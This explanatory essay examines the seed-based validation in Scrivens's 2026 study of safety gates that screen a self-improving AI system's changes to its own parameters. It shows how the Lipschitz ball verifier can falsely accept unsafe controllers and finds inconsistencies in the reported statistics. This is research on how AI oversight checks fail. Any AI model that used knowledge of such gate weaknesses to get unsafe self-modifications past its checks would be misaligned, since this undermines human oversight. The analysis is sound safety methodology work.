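# Checking Positive Safety Verification Results Across Five Random Seeds: What It Can and Cannot Establish

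## Seeds, oracles and claims that a system has been verified

Machine learning experiments use random numbers at nearly every stage, including to set a network's starting values, choose which changes to try and pick test situations. Two runs of the same experiment can therefore give different results, so researchers commonly repeat a run several times, often five, with a different random seed each time. A paper on AI safety, for example, may report that a safety check let no dangerous change through and that five seeds gave the same answer. How strongly this agreement supports the paper's claim depends on what the seeds vary and what kind of claim it is.

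*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two ways of screening the changes that an AI system makes to itself. All the learned classifiers failed the study's criteria, while a geometric test called the Lipschitz ball verifier met them. Scrivens reports using deterministic oracles throughout, and five-seed validation "for all positive verification results".

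### What a seed fixes

A computer can't produce true randomness by calculation, so it uses a formula that turns each number into the next, in a sequence that looks patternless. The random seed is the number the formula starts from. *Using the seed* (Cafiero, 2025) demonstrates this in the programming language Python. When the seed is 42, the first three numbers Python generates between 0 and 1 are 0.639, 0.025 and 0.275. Resetting the seed to 42 produces the same three numbers, to the last digit.

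Suppose a small program draws three random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many exceed one half. Under seed 42 the answer is always 1, however many times the program is run. Under seed 1 the same program draws 0.134, 0.847 and 0.764, so the answer is 2. Rerunning the program under the same seed therefore checks only whether the result is reproducible, and getting a new draw requires a new seed. In a paper, n=5 usually means five complete repetitions of the experiment, each under its own seed. Each repetition is called a seed run.

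Even with identical seeds, results may differ across hardware or software releases, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used machine learning library. On Python's bug tracker, rhettinger (2020), a Python developer, explained that the language's developers keep the basic random number generator stable between versions, but not the functions built on it. They had changed the function that picks random whole numbers because the old method didn't spread its picks evenly enough.

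### Gates, oracles and the operating domain

A self-improving system proposes changes to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In Scrivens's simplest experiment, the system is a neural network controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot across a square area with three round obstacles. Each proposed change nudges all the parameters at once. Some changes make the controller unsafe, meaning that the robot's centre enters an obstacle.

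An oracle is the procedure an experiment treats as the ground truth for whether a system is safe. In this experiment, the oracle simulates the robot along 15 trajectories of 200 steps each, which takes about 410 milliseconds per controller. Larger systems could take far longer to check. The companion theory paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), assumes an oracle that needs exhaustive simulation or a formal proof. Researchers therefore use a safety gate, a quick test that accepts or rejects each proposed change without calling the oracle. They use the oracle afterwards to check the gate's decisions.

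The term "oracle" comes from software testing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. It distinguishes a test oracle, which is an actual procedure that returns true or false for a given test, from the ground truth, which is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Outside trivial cases, nobody has access to the ground truth. Scrivens calls the robot simulation a ground-truth oracle, choosing to use its results in place of the truth. That choice may be reasonable, but no run of the experiment tests it.

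A deterministic oracle always returns the same verdict for the same system. Scrivens makes the oracle deterministic by fixing its own seeds and its list of start and target positions. If the oracle drew new positions at every call, a borderline controller might pass on one call and fail on the next.

Each pair of start and target positions is one scenario, and the fixed set of scenarios that a safety claim covers is its operating domain. The robot experiment has 100 scenarios, so "safe" means safe on those 100, and a controller that avoids every obstacle in them may still hit one in a scenario outside the set. Scrivens acknowledges this restriction, points out that engineering standards for aircraft software and cars work in the same way, and argues that a classifier's accuracy also holds only for the kind of data it was trained on. The last point seems right, but it shows that the two approaches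 share the restriction, without removing it from either.

### Two probabilities that people swap

A gate is sound if every change it accepts is safe. Most gates are not sound, and two rates describe how they perform. The false acceptance rate, written δ, is the probability that the gate accepts a change, given that the change is unsafe. The true positive rate is the probability that it accepts a change, given that the change is safe. You need both rates because a gate that rejects every change has a δ of zero but is useless.

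δ is not the probability that an accepted change is unsafe. Suppose a gate has a δ of 10% and a true positive rate of 80%, and 1,000 proposed changes arrive, of which 190 are safe. (The gate is invented; the share of safe changes is roughly what Scrivens found for random changes to a safe controller.)

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes | 81 | 729 | 810 |
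| Safe changes | 152 | 38 | 190 |
| All changes | 233 | 767 | 1,000 |

In the top row, P(accept given unsafe) is 81/810, or 10%. In the first column, P(unsafe given accept) is 81/233, or about 35%. If the same gate receives 1,000 changes of which only 50 are unsafe, it accepts 5 of the 50 and 760 of the other 950, so fewer than 1% of the accepted changes are unsafe. This percentage is lower because the batch contains fewer unsafe changes, not because the gate has improved.

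Screening tests can mislead doctors in the same way. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 9% of those with a positive result have it. The 90% detection rate is the test's sensitivity, and the share of positive results that are correct is its positive predictive value. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity as a fairly stable feature of a test, while the predictive value changes with how common the disease is. Medical students and professionals often confuse the two, according to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*.

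Measuring a safety gate's δ requires unsafe changes, because they form the denominator. If every change in a batch is safe, the top row of the table is empty and δ is 0/0. The gate has made no false acceptances, but a claim that its δ is zero needs some other argument.

Where there are cases to count, the resulting rate is still only an estimate, and papers often report it with a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times and the assumptions behind the calculation held, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any one published interval, which, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* states, either contains the true value or doesn't.

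### The Lipschitz ball

The Lipschitz ball verifier is a gate that tries to get δ to zero by geometry. The idea is that if a controller keeps well clear of every obstacle, then a slightly different controller should keep clear too, and with the right two numbers one can say how slight "slightly" has to be. Scrivens sets out the construction, which goes like this:

1. Find a controller that is safe on every scenario in the operating domain, and measure the closest it ever comes to an obstacle, over all scenarios and all moments. This smallest distance is the margin, m. A search through 5,000 random networks turned up one with m = 0.3260, in an area 20 units across.
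2. Find a number L such that the robot's path never shifts by more than L units for each unit of change in the parameters. The size of a change is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old and new parameters, taken in 240 dimensions instead of three. L is a Lipschitz constant, and for this network Scrivens used 44.57, an estimate.
3. Divide the margin by L to get a radius: r = m/L = 0.3260 / 44.57 = 0.00731.
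4. Accept a new controller if and only if its distance from the original is less than r.

The proof that this works takes one line. Write θ₀ for the parameters of the original controller and θ for those of the new one. Then

shift in path ≤ L × ‖θ − θ₀‖ < L × r = m.

The original path never came closer than the margin m to an obstacle, and the new path differs from it by less than m, so the new path can't touch an obstacle. This argument doesn't rely on probabilities. For example, a change of size 0.005 can shift the path by at most 44.57 × 0.005 = 0.223, which leaves a clearance of at least 0.103. A change of size 0.01 might shift it by 0.446, which is more than the margin, so the gate rejects it.

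That second controller may well be safe. The gate accepts only what the argument covers, which is a ball of radius 0.00731 around θ₀. Spread evenly over 240 parameters, that allows a change of less than 0.0005 in each. When Scrivens tested the classifiers on this robot, the random changes had a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, so a typical change was about 0.155 long, or some twenty times the radius. Fewer than one in a million such changes fall inside the ball. The gate stays sound by rejecting nearly all large changes, so it has a useful true positive rate only if the system proposes very small steps.

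The gate takes very little compute because it only calculates one distance and compares it with r, without running any simulation. But if the measured margin is too large, or if L is too small for even one direction of change, the last step of the proof fails and the gate may accept something unsafe.

### Three things that go by the name of verification

Strictly, verifying a system means proving something about it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines neural network verification as a formal check that some property holds for every input in a given region. The ball verifier's claim has the same form, but it covers every nearby network instead of every input. If the bound L is derived mathematically, as it is for some of Scrivens's results, then zero false acceptances on the operating domain is a theorem. Testing on five seeds can't strengthen that theorem, but it might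 expose a mistake in the program that implements it, which is useful because such mistakes happen. Zhou and colleagues built networks with known hidden violations, and three established verifiers returned "verified" for some of them.

The same proof can also use a measured value of L, as it does for the radius of 0.00731. To get L = 44.57, Scrivens tried 300 small changes to the controller, recorded how far the path shifted per unit of change, and multiplied the largest ratio by 2.5. The proof then shows that the gate is sound if 44.57 really is an upper bound. Running more seeds can test that bound, provided each new seed also draws a new sample of changes. The largest ratio in the original sample must have been about 17.8, so a single direction in which the path moves more than 2.5 times as fast would refute the bound. If five samples contain no such direction, the bound becomes more believable,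 but it's hard to say by how much, since a few hundred directions are not many in a space of 240 dimensions and the dangerous ones may be rare.

A clean test record, in which a researcher samples some changes, runs the oracle on each and finds no failures, is not backed by a theorem. Further seeds add more cases of the same kind, and researchers can use statistics to calculate how much those cases rule out, but rare failures remain possible. Strong automated searches did not find the violations that Zhou and colleagues planted. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, these violations were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly.

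One paper can contain all three kinds, sometimes described with the same word. After building the ball, Scrivens drew 200 random controllers from inside it, ran the oracle on them, and reported the 200 passes as 100% soundness. Scrivens's theory paper defines soundness as a property of every controller the gate could accept, and the 200 tested controllers are a sample of those.

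## The five-seed check in the Lipschitz ball study

Scrivens, an independent researcher, posted the study on 26 March 2026. Its experiments use seed 42 by default, while a separate fixed seed, 12345, generates the 100 scenarios the oracle uses to judge the robot controller. Scrivens repeated five experiments with five seeds each. These five experiments are the evidence behind the phrase "all positive verification results", and three of them use ball chaining, an extension of the Lipschitz ball verifier.

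### Moving the ball

A system that can never leave a ball as small as the robot controller's can't improve by much. Ball chaining lets it travel further by moving the ball:

1. Run the oracle on the current controller, measure its margin, estimate L and compute the radius.
2. Propose a batch of changes and accept those that fall inside the ball, without calling the oracle.
3. Take the accepted controller with the best score and run the oracle on it, to confirm that it is safe with some margin left.
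4. Put a new ball around that controller and start again.

For the robot, Scrivens ran ten such links with 50 proposals in each. The oracle therefore had to approve about ten controllers instead of 500, although estimating L at every link also takes simulations. In the run that Scrivens reports link by link, the controllers passed closer to the obstacles as their scores improved. The margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050, and the radius shrank with it from 0.050 to 0.007.

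The same procedure gave different results on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Its controller has 496 parameters and runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Without obstacles, the margin nearly doubled over ten links and the radius grew tenfold. Scrivens then added two circular obstacles, which left only 41% of random controllers safe. In the printed run, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and the reward didn't improve over the last few links.

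The remaining two experiments stay inside one ball. In "ball construction", the program proposes 500 random changes to the robot controller. In "directed improvement", it tries ten tiny changes to estimate which direction raises the score, then steps that way. If a step would leave the ball, the program pulls it back to 95% of the radius.

| Experiment | System | Result over five seeds | Entry under δ |
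|---|---|---|---|
| Ball construction | Robot | 500 of 500 accepted, ± 0 | 0 in all seeds |
| Directed improvement | Robot | score +2.95% ± 0.23% | 0 in all seeds |
| Ball chaining | Robot | score +10.4% ± 0.4% | 0 in all seeds |
| Ball chaining | Reacher | reward +4.31 ± 0.08 | 0 in all seeds |
| Ball chaining with obstacles | Reacher | reward +3.21 ± 0.02 | average of 1.4 false acceptances |

The number after each ± is the standard deviation across the five seeds, which measures how far a single run typically lies from the average. Scrivens also reports 95% confidence intervals for the four gains, which are somewhat narrower than the usual method for five runs would give.

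The gains look steady, and on Reacher there is some reason to think the steadiness is informative. The seeds evidently changed the path that the system took, since without obstacles the five chains ended at very different distances from where they started (17.2 times the first radius on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9). Yet the reward gains differed by only about 2%.

### Results outside the five-seed check

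The phrase "all positive verification results" promises more than the table delivers. Several experiments in which the ball verifier succeeded have no five-seed line:

- **Scaling.** Scrivens built balls around seven networks with between 84 and 17,408 parameters and found every tested controller inside them safe.
- **Architecture.** Four controllers of a simpler design, with 130 to 4,610 parameters, also scored 100%. A variant that computes a separate L for each group of parameters gave a radius up to 37 times larger, provided that the system changes only that group.
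- **Language model.** Scrivens trained a small set of added parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, for 200 steps. The gate accepted 158 of the steps, and the oracle found no violation at any of its 42 checks. (A longer list of test prompts gave a less happy result.)

The language model run is among the results that Scrivens puts in the abstract, and it is the closest of them to the systems people worry about. The phrase could be defended only by a narrow reading that leaves this run out and covers just the experiments on robots that build a ball or improve a controller inside one. Computing time doesn't seem to have been the obstacle to checking more seeds. Scrivens gives the length of the run as 754 seconds in one place and the time for the oracle calls alone as about 21 minutes in another. By either figure, four more seeds would have taken an hour or two on one rented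 graphics processor.

### Why every seed accepted 500 out of 500

For ball construction, the table shows that the gate accepted all 500 proposals in every seed, with a standard deviation of zero. This is not strong confirmation, because the size of the proposals guaranteed the result.

The random numbers that a proposal adds to the 240 parameters have a standard deviation of σ = 0.00033, so the typical length of the whole change is

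σ × √240 = 0.00033 × 15.49 = 0.00511.

With so many parameters, large and small random numbers largely balance out, so the lengths hardly vary. Their standard deviation is about σ/√2, or 0.000233. The radius is 0.00731, which puts the edge of the ball

(0.00731 − 0.00511) / 0.000233 ≈ 9.4

standard deviations beyond a typical proposal. The five seeds made 2,500 proposals between them, and the chance that even one fell outside the ball is less than one in ten trillion. A seed run with 499 acceptances would have been a sign of a bug.

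This calculation assumes that the program draws every proposal around the centre of the ball, which the result makes likely. If each accepted change had become the starting point for the next, rejections would have begun almost at once. Two steps would typically have ended 0.0072 from the centre, right at the edge, and three steps 0.0089 from it, well outside.

An appendix gives the acceptance rate at this step size as about 50%. This matches neither the observed 500 acceptances out of 500 nor the calculation for a fixed centre, which would need a σ of about 0.00047 to reach 50%. In single tests on Reacher and on Swimmer, another MuJoCo robot, Scrivens did choose σ so that the typical length matched the radius. The gate accepted 107 of 200 proposals on Reacher and 105 of 200 on Swimmer. Those counts could change under a new seed, so repeating these tests would give some information.

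The gate never runs the robot, so acceptance also doesn't show whether the controllers are safe. Even if L were a hundred times too small, making the ball a hundred times too large and full of controllers that crash, the gate would still have accepted 500 out of 500.

In the last column of the table, Scrivens makes the safety claim by reporting a δ of zero. But the gate rejected nothing, so if it made no false acceptances, all 500 proposals were safe and δ is 0/0, which is undefined. The same is true for the other four seeds. The experiment can instead estimate the probability that an accepted change is unsafe, and across the five seeds 0 of 2,500 accepted changes were unsafe. This is evidence of safety, but it comes from a narrow part of the ball. Nearly all the proposals lay at around 70% of the radius, and almost certainly none went beyond 85%. In 240 dimensions, practically all of a ball's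 volume lies beyond 85% of the radius, where a change also has the most room to do harm. The separate test of 200 controllers drawn from inside the ball may have reached this outer region, depending on how the program drew them.

### Six false acceptances or seven

The gate failed in only one of the five experiments, Reacher with obstacles. Scrivens writes that four of the five seeds had a δ of zero and that one seed produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks, which matches ten links of 40 proposals. In the same sentence, Scrivens reports an average of 1.4 false acceptances per seed, a standard deviation of 2.6 and a rate of 0.35%.

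These figures don't fit together. If one seed had 6 false acceptances and the other four had none, the average is 6/5, or 1.2. An average of 1.4 over five seeds requires a total of 7, and so does a rate of 0.35%, since 7 out of 2,000 checks is 0.35% and 6 out of 2,000 is 0.30%. The standard deviation then narrows down how the 7 were spread over the seeds:

| False acceptances in the five seeds | Average | Standard deviation | Rate |
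|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.30% |
| 7, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 0.35% |
| 6, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.35% |
| 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.35% |
| Printed figures | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.35% |

For 6, 1, 0, 0, 0, the squared distances from the average are 21.16, 0.16 and three times 1.96, which add up to 27.2. Dividing by 4, as is usual for a sample of five, gives 6.8, whose square root is 2.6. Every other way of spreading 7 over five seeds gives a different standard deviation. Some programs divide by 5 instead, but then no way of spreading the 7 gives 2.6.

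So the printed statistics imply two failing seeds, one with 6 false acceptances and one with 1, but the sentence mentions only one failing seed. This arithmetic can't show which of the published numbers is wrong. Scrivens may have overlooked the seed with one failure, or may have computed the average from a different set of runs. The logs would show which happened, but the study's record on the research archive Zenodo, marked version 1, holds a single PDF and no code or logs. An appendix lists 17 scripts by name, including one for this experiment.

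The difference is only one extra failure in 2,000 checks, but it matters because it affects how people interpret the result. They will probably read "4 of 5 seeds" as one unlucky run, whereas two failing runs in five would make failure look like an ordinary outcome of the experiment.

The 0.35% is the share of all checks that ended in a false acceptance. It is also easy to mistake for δ, because it appears in a discussion of δ, but calculating δ requires the number of unsafe proposals, which Scrivens doesn't give. The three chains that Scrivens prints offer a hint about that number. In each, the first link ends at about 95% of its radius (0.047 out of 0.0499 for the robot, 0.070 out of 0.074 for Reacher and 0.080 out of 0.084 for Reacher with obstacles). The directed improvement program pulls steps that go too far back to that same point. If the chaining program does the same, every proposal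 landed inside the ball and the gate accepted all of them, including the unsafe ones. The measured δ in the failing seed would then be 6/6, or 100%. If the gate also rejected some unsafe proposals, δ was lower, but the published figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

During chaining, the oracle checks each controller before it becomes the centre of the next ball, so an unsafe controller that the gate accepts can't extend the chain. But the gate is meant to let a system adopt changes without waiting for the oracle, and a system that ran each accepted controller immediately would have run six unsafe ones between checks.

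The failures also mean that some margin or some value of L was wrong, since the proof rules out a false acceptance when both are right. In the chain that Scrivens prints for this experiment, the radius more than tripled from the third link to the fourth, from 0.058 to 0.192, although the margin had fallen. The estimate of L must therefore have dropped by a factor of nearly five. L may really differ that much between controllers, but estimates that vary this much could easily be too low now and then.

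That chain comes from one of the clean seeds, which Scrivens calls representative. If Scrivens had run only that seed, the study would have reported zero false acceptances with obstacles as well. Running five seeds exposed the failure, and Scrivens published it. The reward figures would not have revealed it, because the gains were within a few hundredths of each other across all five seeds, including those in which the gate accepted unsafe controllers.

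However, the study's summaries leave out this failure. The abstract and conclusion report a δ of zero for the Reacher chains, which holds for the version without obstacles, and the final scorecard lists a δ of zero for ball chaining without noting the exception.

### Stated limitations and outside responses

Scrivens lists nine limitations, starting with the restriction to a fixed operating domain and the estimation of L. Scrivens derives bounds mathematically for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, but for the language model the zero δ depends on the estimate of L being right. The radii in the MuJoCo tests also rely on estimates, even though those networks are small. Scrivens also concedes that larger networks need smaller steps, that the robot environments are standard test beds, that the largest model had 7.6 billion parameters, and that the ten-prompt oracle tests the mechanism and can't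 certify a language model for real use. Each guarantee covers only one ball, so it has to be established again whenever the ball moves.

In another item on the list, Scrivens expects the margin to shrink towards zero when the system keeps pushing against a constraint, as it did in the run with obstacles. But nothing on the list links this to the false acceptances or concerns the number of seeds.

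Perhaps the most important limitation the study reports is its lack of adversarial analysis. All the proposals came from random draws or from attempts to raise a score, and nobody searched for an unsafe controller inside the ball. Such a search would directly target the kind of case that could refute the bound on L.

Nobody appears to have published a reproduction of the experiments or a reply that examines the seed results. The only substantial discussion is Floyd's newsletter essay *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, which uses the study to argue that a larger classifier can't replace a verifier. Floyd endorses the study's argument but relies on the abstract and doesn't recheck the numbers, so the essay adds no new evidence.

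Floyd proposes a test for any evaluation that people want to trust, and its first question is whether a third party can replay the evaluation exactly on another machine. This should be unusually easy for a study with deterministic oracles and fixed seeds, and Scrivens puts the total running time at two to three hours. But an outsider with only the PDF would have to rewrite the programs first. Even small differences in how the new programs draw random numbers would change the seed runs, so the disputed count of false acceptances would probably differ.

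## Why positive results are repeated and negative results often are not

Scrivens ran the ball verifier's main experiments under five seeds, but ran the classifiers under seed 42 alone and gives no spread for their results. Scrivens doesn't explain the difference. A reasonable argument for it has four premises:

1. "This gate never accepts an unsafe change" is a universal claim. One counterexample refutes it, and each new seed is another chance to find one.
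2. A single clean run may be luck.
3. Wrongly trusting a gate costs more than wrongly distrusting it.
4. Authors can choose, knowingly or not, the seed that looks best.

All four are roughly true, but they also apply to negative results more than one might expect.

### Universal claims on both sides

One run in which a gate accepts a change that the oracle finds unsafe is enough to refute the claim that the gate never accepts unsafe changes, and no rerun can alter that. But Scrivens concludes from the classifier tests that every classifier fails, which is also a universal claim. A failing run shows only that the classifier tested does not always work, and the universal claim would be false if a single classifier worked. A researcher looking for one would try other kinds of classifier and also other seeds, since a network trained from a new seed is a different classifier.

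The definition of failure also matters. Scrivens sets two conditions for an endless series of proposed changes. The sum of the false acceptance rates δ over all steps must be finite, so that total risk stays bounded. The sum of the true positive rates must be infinite, so that the system never stops improving. A few false acceptances break neither condition, and no finite experiment can show whether either sum converges.

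For a classifier that never changes, arithmetic fills the gap. If δ is constant and above zero, its sum grows forever. In one test, the δ of five fixed classifiers added up to between 41 and 60 over 200 steps, or 0.2 to 0.3 per step. Another seed would reverse the verdict only by bringing δ to exactly zero, which is hard to believe. (The test is also very easy to fail, since a constant δ of one in a billion would fail it too.)

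The ranking of the classifiers is much less certain. The best total was 41 and the next best 47, and if these are counts of errors among 200 unsafe changes, each would typically vary by about six through chance alone. A gate that Scrivens retrained during the run rejected everything after step 42. This result is also uncertain, because the behavior may be typical of such gates or specific to one training history.

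Repeating a positive result helps only if a new seed could produce a counterexample. Five seeds couldn't produce one for the ball's 500 acceptances out of 500, because the size of the proposals had already determined that count. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes the more demanding approach of also running each safety check on deliberately broken models to show that the check can fail.

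### Unlucky runs and weak baselines

A training run can score badly by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that "A scored x, B scored y, therefore B is worse" assumes that training A again would give x again. It tested this assumption and found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually quote.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how many problems a language model loses for each one it gains when it trains on its own answers. For one training method, the ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.53 depending on the seed, so the same method could look helpful or harmful. A single seed would have given the wrong answer about which of two methods did more damage. The paper also describes a 10-point fall in the model's refusals that appeared only because the test was too small. An author who repeats only positive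 results would have published this false alarm about safety.

Random seeds alone can even make the same method look better in one set of runs than in another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs that differed only in their seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

This is most harmful when the negative result serves as the baseline for a new method. If the new method gets five seeds and the old one gets a single unlucky seed, the comparison favours the new method and the results table doesn't show why. Tuning the baseline poorly has the same effect. *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2022) lists leaving competitors at their default settings among the questionable practices that can make any method look superior. *A Living Leaderboard for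 Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) compared results across 885 papers and found that 67.1% of the papers analysed gave at least one method a score significantly below one already published for it. Ritzert acknowledges that some of these differences may come from incompatible set-ups, but the figure is still worrying. Running more seeds wouldn't fix poor tuning, because it would only give a more precise score for a badly tuned baseline.

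The larger problem in Scrivens's study is that the two kinds of gate were tested on different changes. The ball's 500 acceptances came from changes thirty times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. All of these small changes were safe, so a gate that accepts everything would have scored just as well. When Scrivens tested the ball on the larger changes, it accepted none. A fair comparison would also test the classifiers on the small changes.

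### What the impossibility theorem covers

A theorem, proved in two steps in Scrivens's companion paper, supports the negative results better than more seeds would. If no classifier can meet the two conditions, one run per classifier is only an illustration.

The first concerns a single decision. Suppose safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that wherever safe changes can land among the classifier's possible inputs, unsafe ones can land too. Then, provided the two distributions aren't too far apart in a technical sense,

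TPR ≤ C × δ^β,

where TPR is the true positive rate, C is a constant and β is a number between 0 and 1. Pushing δ towards zero therefore drags the true positive rate down with it.

The second step is to add up the true positive rates over all decisions. If δ falls at least as fast as a power law, c/n^p at step n with p > 1, their total is at most a constant times the sum of 1/n^(pβ). That sum is finite if pβ > 1, and the theorem's assumptions allow a β large enough for this, so the system accepts a few improvements and then practically stops. For example, if δ = 1/n² and β = 0.75, the total risk is 1.64 and the true positive rates add up to at most 2.61 × C.

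The restriction to power laws matters. If δ falls as 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite, but the proof no longer limits the true positive rates, and Scrivens concedes that the best possible classifier could then meet both conditions. So "no classifier can" is too strong, even with overlap. Scrivens regards power laws as covering every practical case and adds a second theorem for any finite number of steps. If the total risk is 1 and the safe and unsafe groups are normally distributed with means one standard deviation apart, the best classifier's true positive rates add up to 9.2 over 100 steps and only 87 over a million. The exception therefore looks unattractive in practice, although 9.2 may be plenty for a short deployment.

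Overlap is the more troublesome condition. It's plausible for a classifier that receives 13 summary numbers, because a safe and an unsafe controller can share the same summary. But ten of the fifteen configurations in Scrivens's largest test received all 240 parameters. With a deterministic oracle, each full set of parameters is either safe or unsafe, so the two classes can't overlap. The ball is an example, since it contains safe changes and no unsafe ones.

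Scrivens defends the overlap assumption partly by showing that the two groups' averages were within 0.1 standard deviations of each other in three simulated systems. Close averages don't establish overlap, because a disc and the ring around it have the same centre without overlapping. The theorem can still limit a particular trained network whose scores for safe and unsafe changes overlap, but a different seed would give a different network with different scores. The failure of those ten configurations is therefore an experimental finding, and it may have a lot to do with having only 1,000 training examples.

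The main theorem also assumes that the mix of safe and unsafe changes stays the same as the system improves. Scrivens has a version for a changing mix, but it requires δ to fall faster.

### The cost of a false alarm

The third premise is right about decisions to deploy a system, where trusting a bad gate may lead to an accident, while distrusting a good one usually just causes delay. But Scrivens also uses the classifier results to recommend that developers build safety gates on verification rather than classification. If those results were wrong and a developer removed a classifier that would have caught dangerous changes, the mistake would reduce safety, not just cause delay. The difference in potential harm is a good reason to check positive results more thoroughly, but not to leave negative results unchecked when people will act on them.

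### Choosing the seeds

The fourth premise is the best reason for repeating positive results but not negative ones, because an author who wants a method to succeed has little incentive to hide a seed on which it succeeded.

Suppose a method passes on half of all seeds. The chance that five seeds chosen in advance all pass is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. If an author instead tries ten seeds and reports the best five, all five reported seeds will pass whenever at least five of the ten do. The chance of that is 638/1,024, or about 0.62.

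| Share of seeds that pass | Five chosen in advance all pass | Best five of ten all pass | Best five of twenty all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

When a run fails, people look for a bug, change something and try again, but they are much less likely to do this after a clean run. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can make this kind of selection without realising it. The selection was sometimes built into the code, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best seed.

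Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, simulated how selecting the best runs affects comparisons between methods. They trained the same image classifier 500 times with different seeds. Then, 1,000 times, they drew ten of those runs, called the best three a new method, and compared them with three runs drawn at random. The fake method won 141 times by a standard statistical test, compared with the roughly 50 wins they expected without selection. It won 345 times by a common rule of thumb, which is that the averages must differ by more than the two standard deviations combined.

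Reporting the best seed can only improve a method's score if its results vary between seeds. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) used 1,965 datasets to measure the gain from reporting the best seed instead of the average over seeds. For random forests, a type of classifier that uses randomness in training, the gain grew from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.026 with a hundred, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Logistic regression gained nothing because its training reached the same answer every time.

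The obvious remedy is to choose the seeds before running anything and then report every run. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) did this when testing a method for detecting whether a language model had trained on benchmark questions. It fixed the analysis in advance and used the same ten seeds for all four training conditions, including the clean control. It reported a clear signal in one model family. It also reported an inconclusive result in the other, where seven of ten seeds showed an effect in the expected direction but the confidence interval included zero.

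Registration has a weakness in computer experiments, where a run may take minutes. Pawel and colleagues point out that researchers can experiment until they like the result and only then write and register the protocol. Taking the seeds from a number nobody knows yet, such as next week's lottery draw, would make this harder. Even without registration, authors can name their seeds. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) lists its five (17, 42, 101, 2024 and 31337) and gives a separate estimate for each. Scrivens doesn't list the five seeds but did report the false acceptances with obstacles, which someone picking seeds to look good would probably have left out.

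### Bethard's safe and risky uses

Picking the best seed is sometimes acceptable. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) sorted 85 articles on language processing by how they used seeds and judged that use risky in 48 of them.

| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Try several and keep the best model | Safe | 12 |
| Combine models from several seeds | Safe | 13 |
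| Measure how much results depend on the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Use one fixed seed throughout | Risky | 24 |
| Compare methods by varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

The first use is safe because the author picks the model on one set of data and reports its score on another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) follows this procedure with 100 seeds. The seed that scored best on the test data was often much better than the seed chosen this way, so picking on the test data would have inflated the reported score. Scrivens's search for a controller with a wide margin is also legitimate, because the resulting guarantee covers only the controller that Scrivens kept.

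Bethard objects to using a single fixed seed, as Scrivens's classifier tests do, because it doesn't guarantee replication and may make a method look worse than it would with another seed. Many researchers consider it good practice to compare methods by varying only the seed, but Bethard objects to this too, because a method has many other settings and varying the seed alone explores a small, biased sample of how it can perform. Running every classifier with five seeds would therefore be an improvement, but it still wouldn't make the comparison fair.

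Bethard's counts are rough. They come from one search for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network", and Bethard alone sorted the articles. The search missed articles that never mention a seed, and Bethard suspects that many of them used a single fixed seed.

### When one run is enough

A single negative run is enough if it contains a counterexample that the oracle has confirmed, or if a proof covers the case and its conditions hold. It may also be enough when no plausible seed could change the verdict, as with the fixed classifiers. But an author who reports a measured rate, ranks several methods or uses a failure as the baseline for a new method should give every method compared the same seeds and comparable tuning. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) runs eight ways of accepting self-improvements on the same 30 seeds and reports the number of false acceptances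 for every run.

One of Scrivens's negative results shows why repeating such results would have been useful. A gate adapted from safe reinforcement learning had a total δ of 34 when it relied on short simulations and 52 when it had full access to the oracle, while its total true positive rate fell from 108 to 37. Better information seems to have made the gate worse on both measures. This could be chance, a bug or a real property of the gate, and a few more seeds would at least have tested whether it was chance. Running them would have taken little time, since the oracle can label 1,000 training examples in about seven minutes.

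## What changing the seed varies and what it leaves the same

A new seed can expose a lucky result only if it changes the random draws that produced the result. Most experiments draw random numbers in several places, and an author who reports five seeds may have varied the draws in all of those places or in only one.

| Where random numbers enter | What a new draw changes | What five agreeing runs support |
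|---|---|---|
| Training | The network's starting values and the order of its examples | A claim about the training method |
| Search for a safe starting system | The system that the experiment begins with | A claim about the search and what follows from it |
| Estimate of a constant such as L | The sample of changes behind the estimate | A claim that the estimate is stable |
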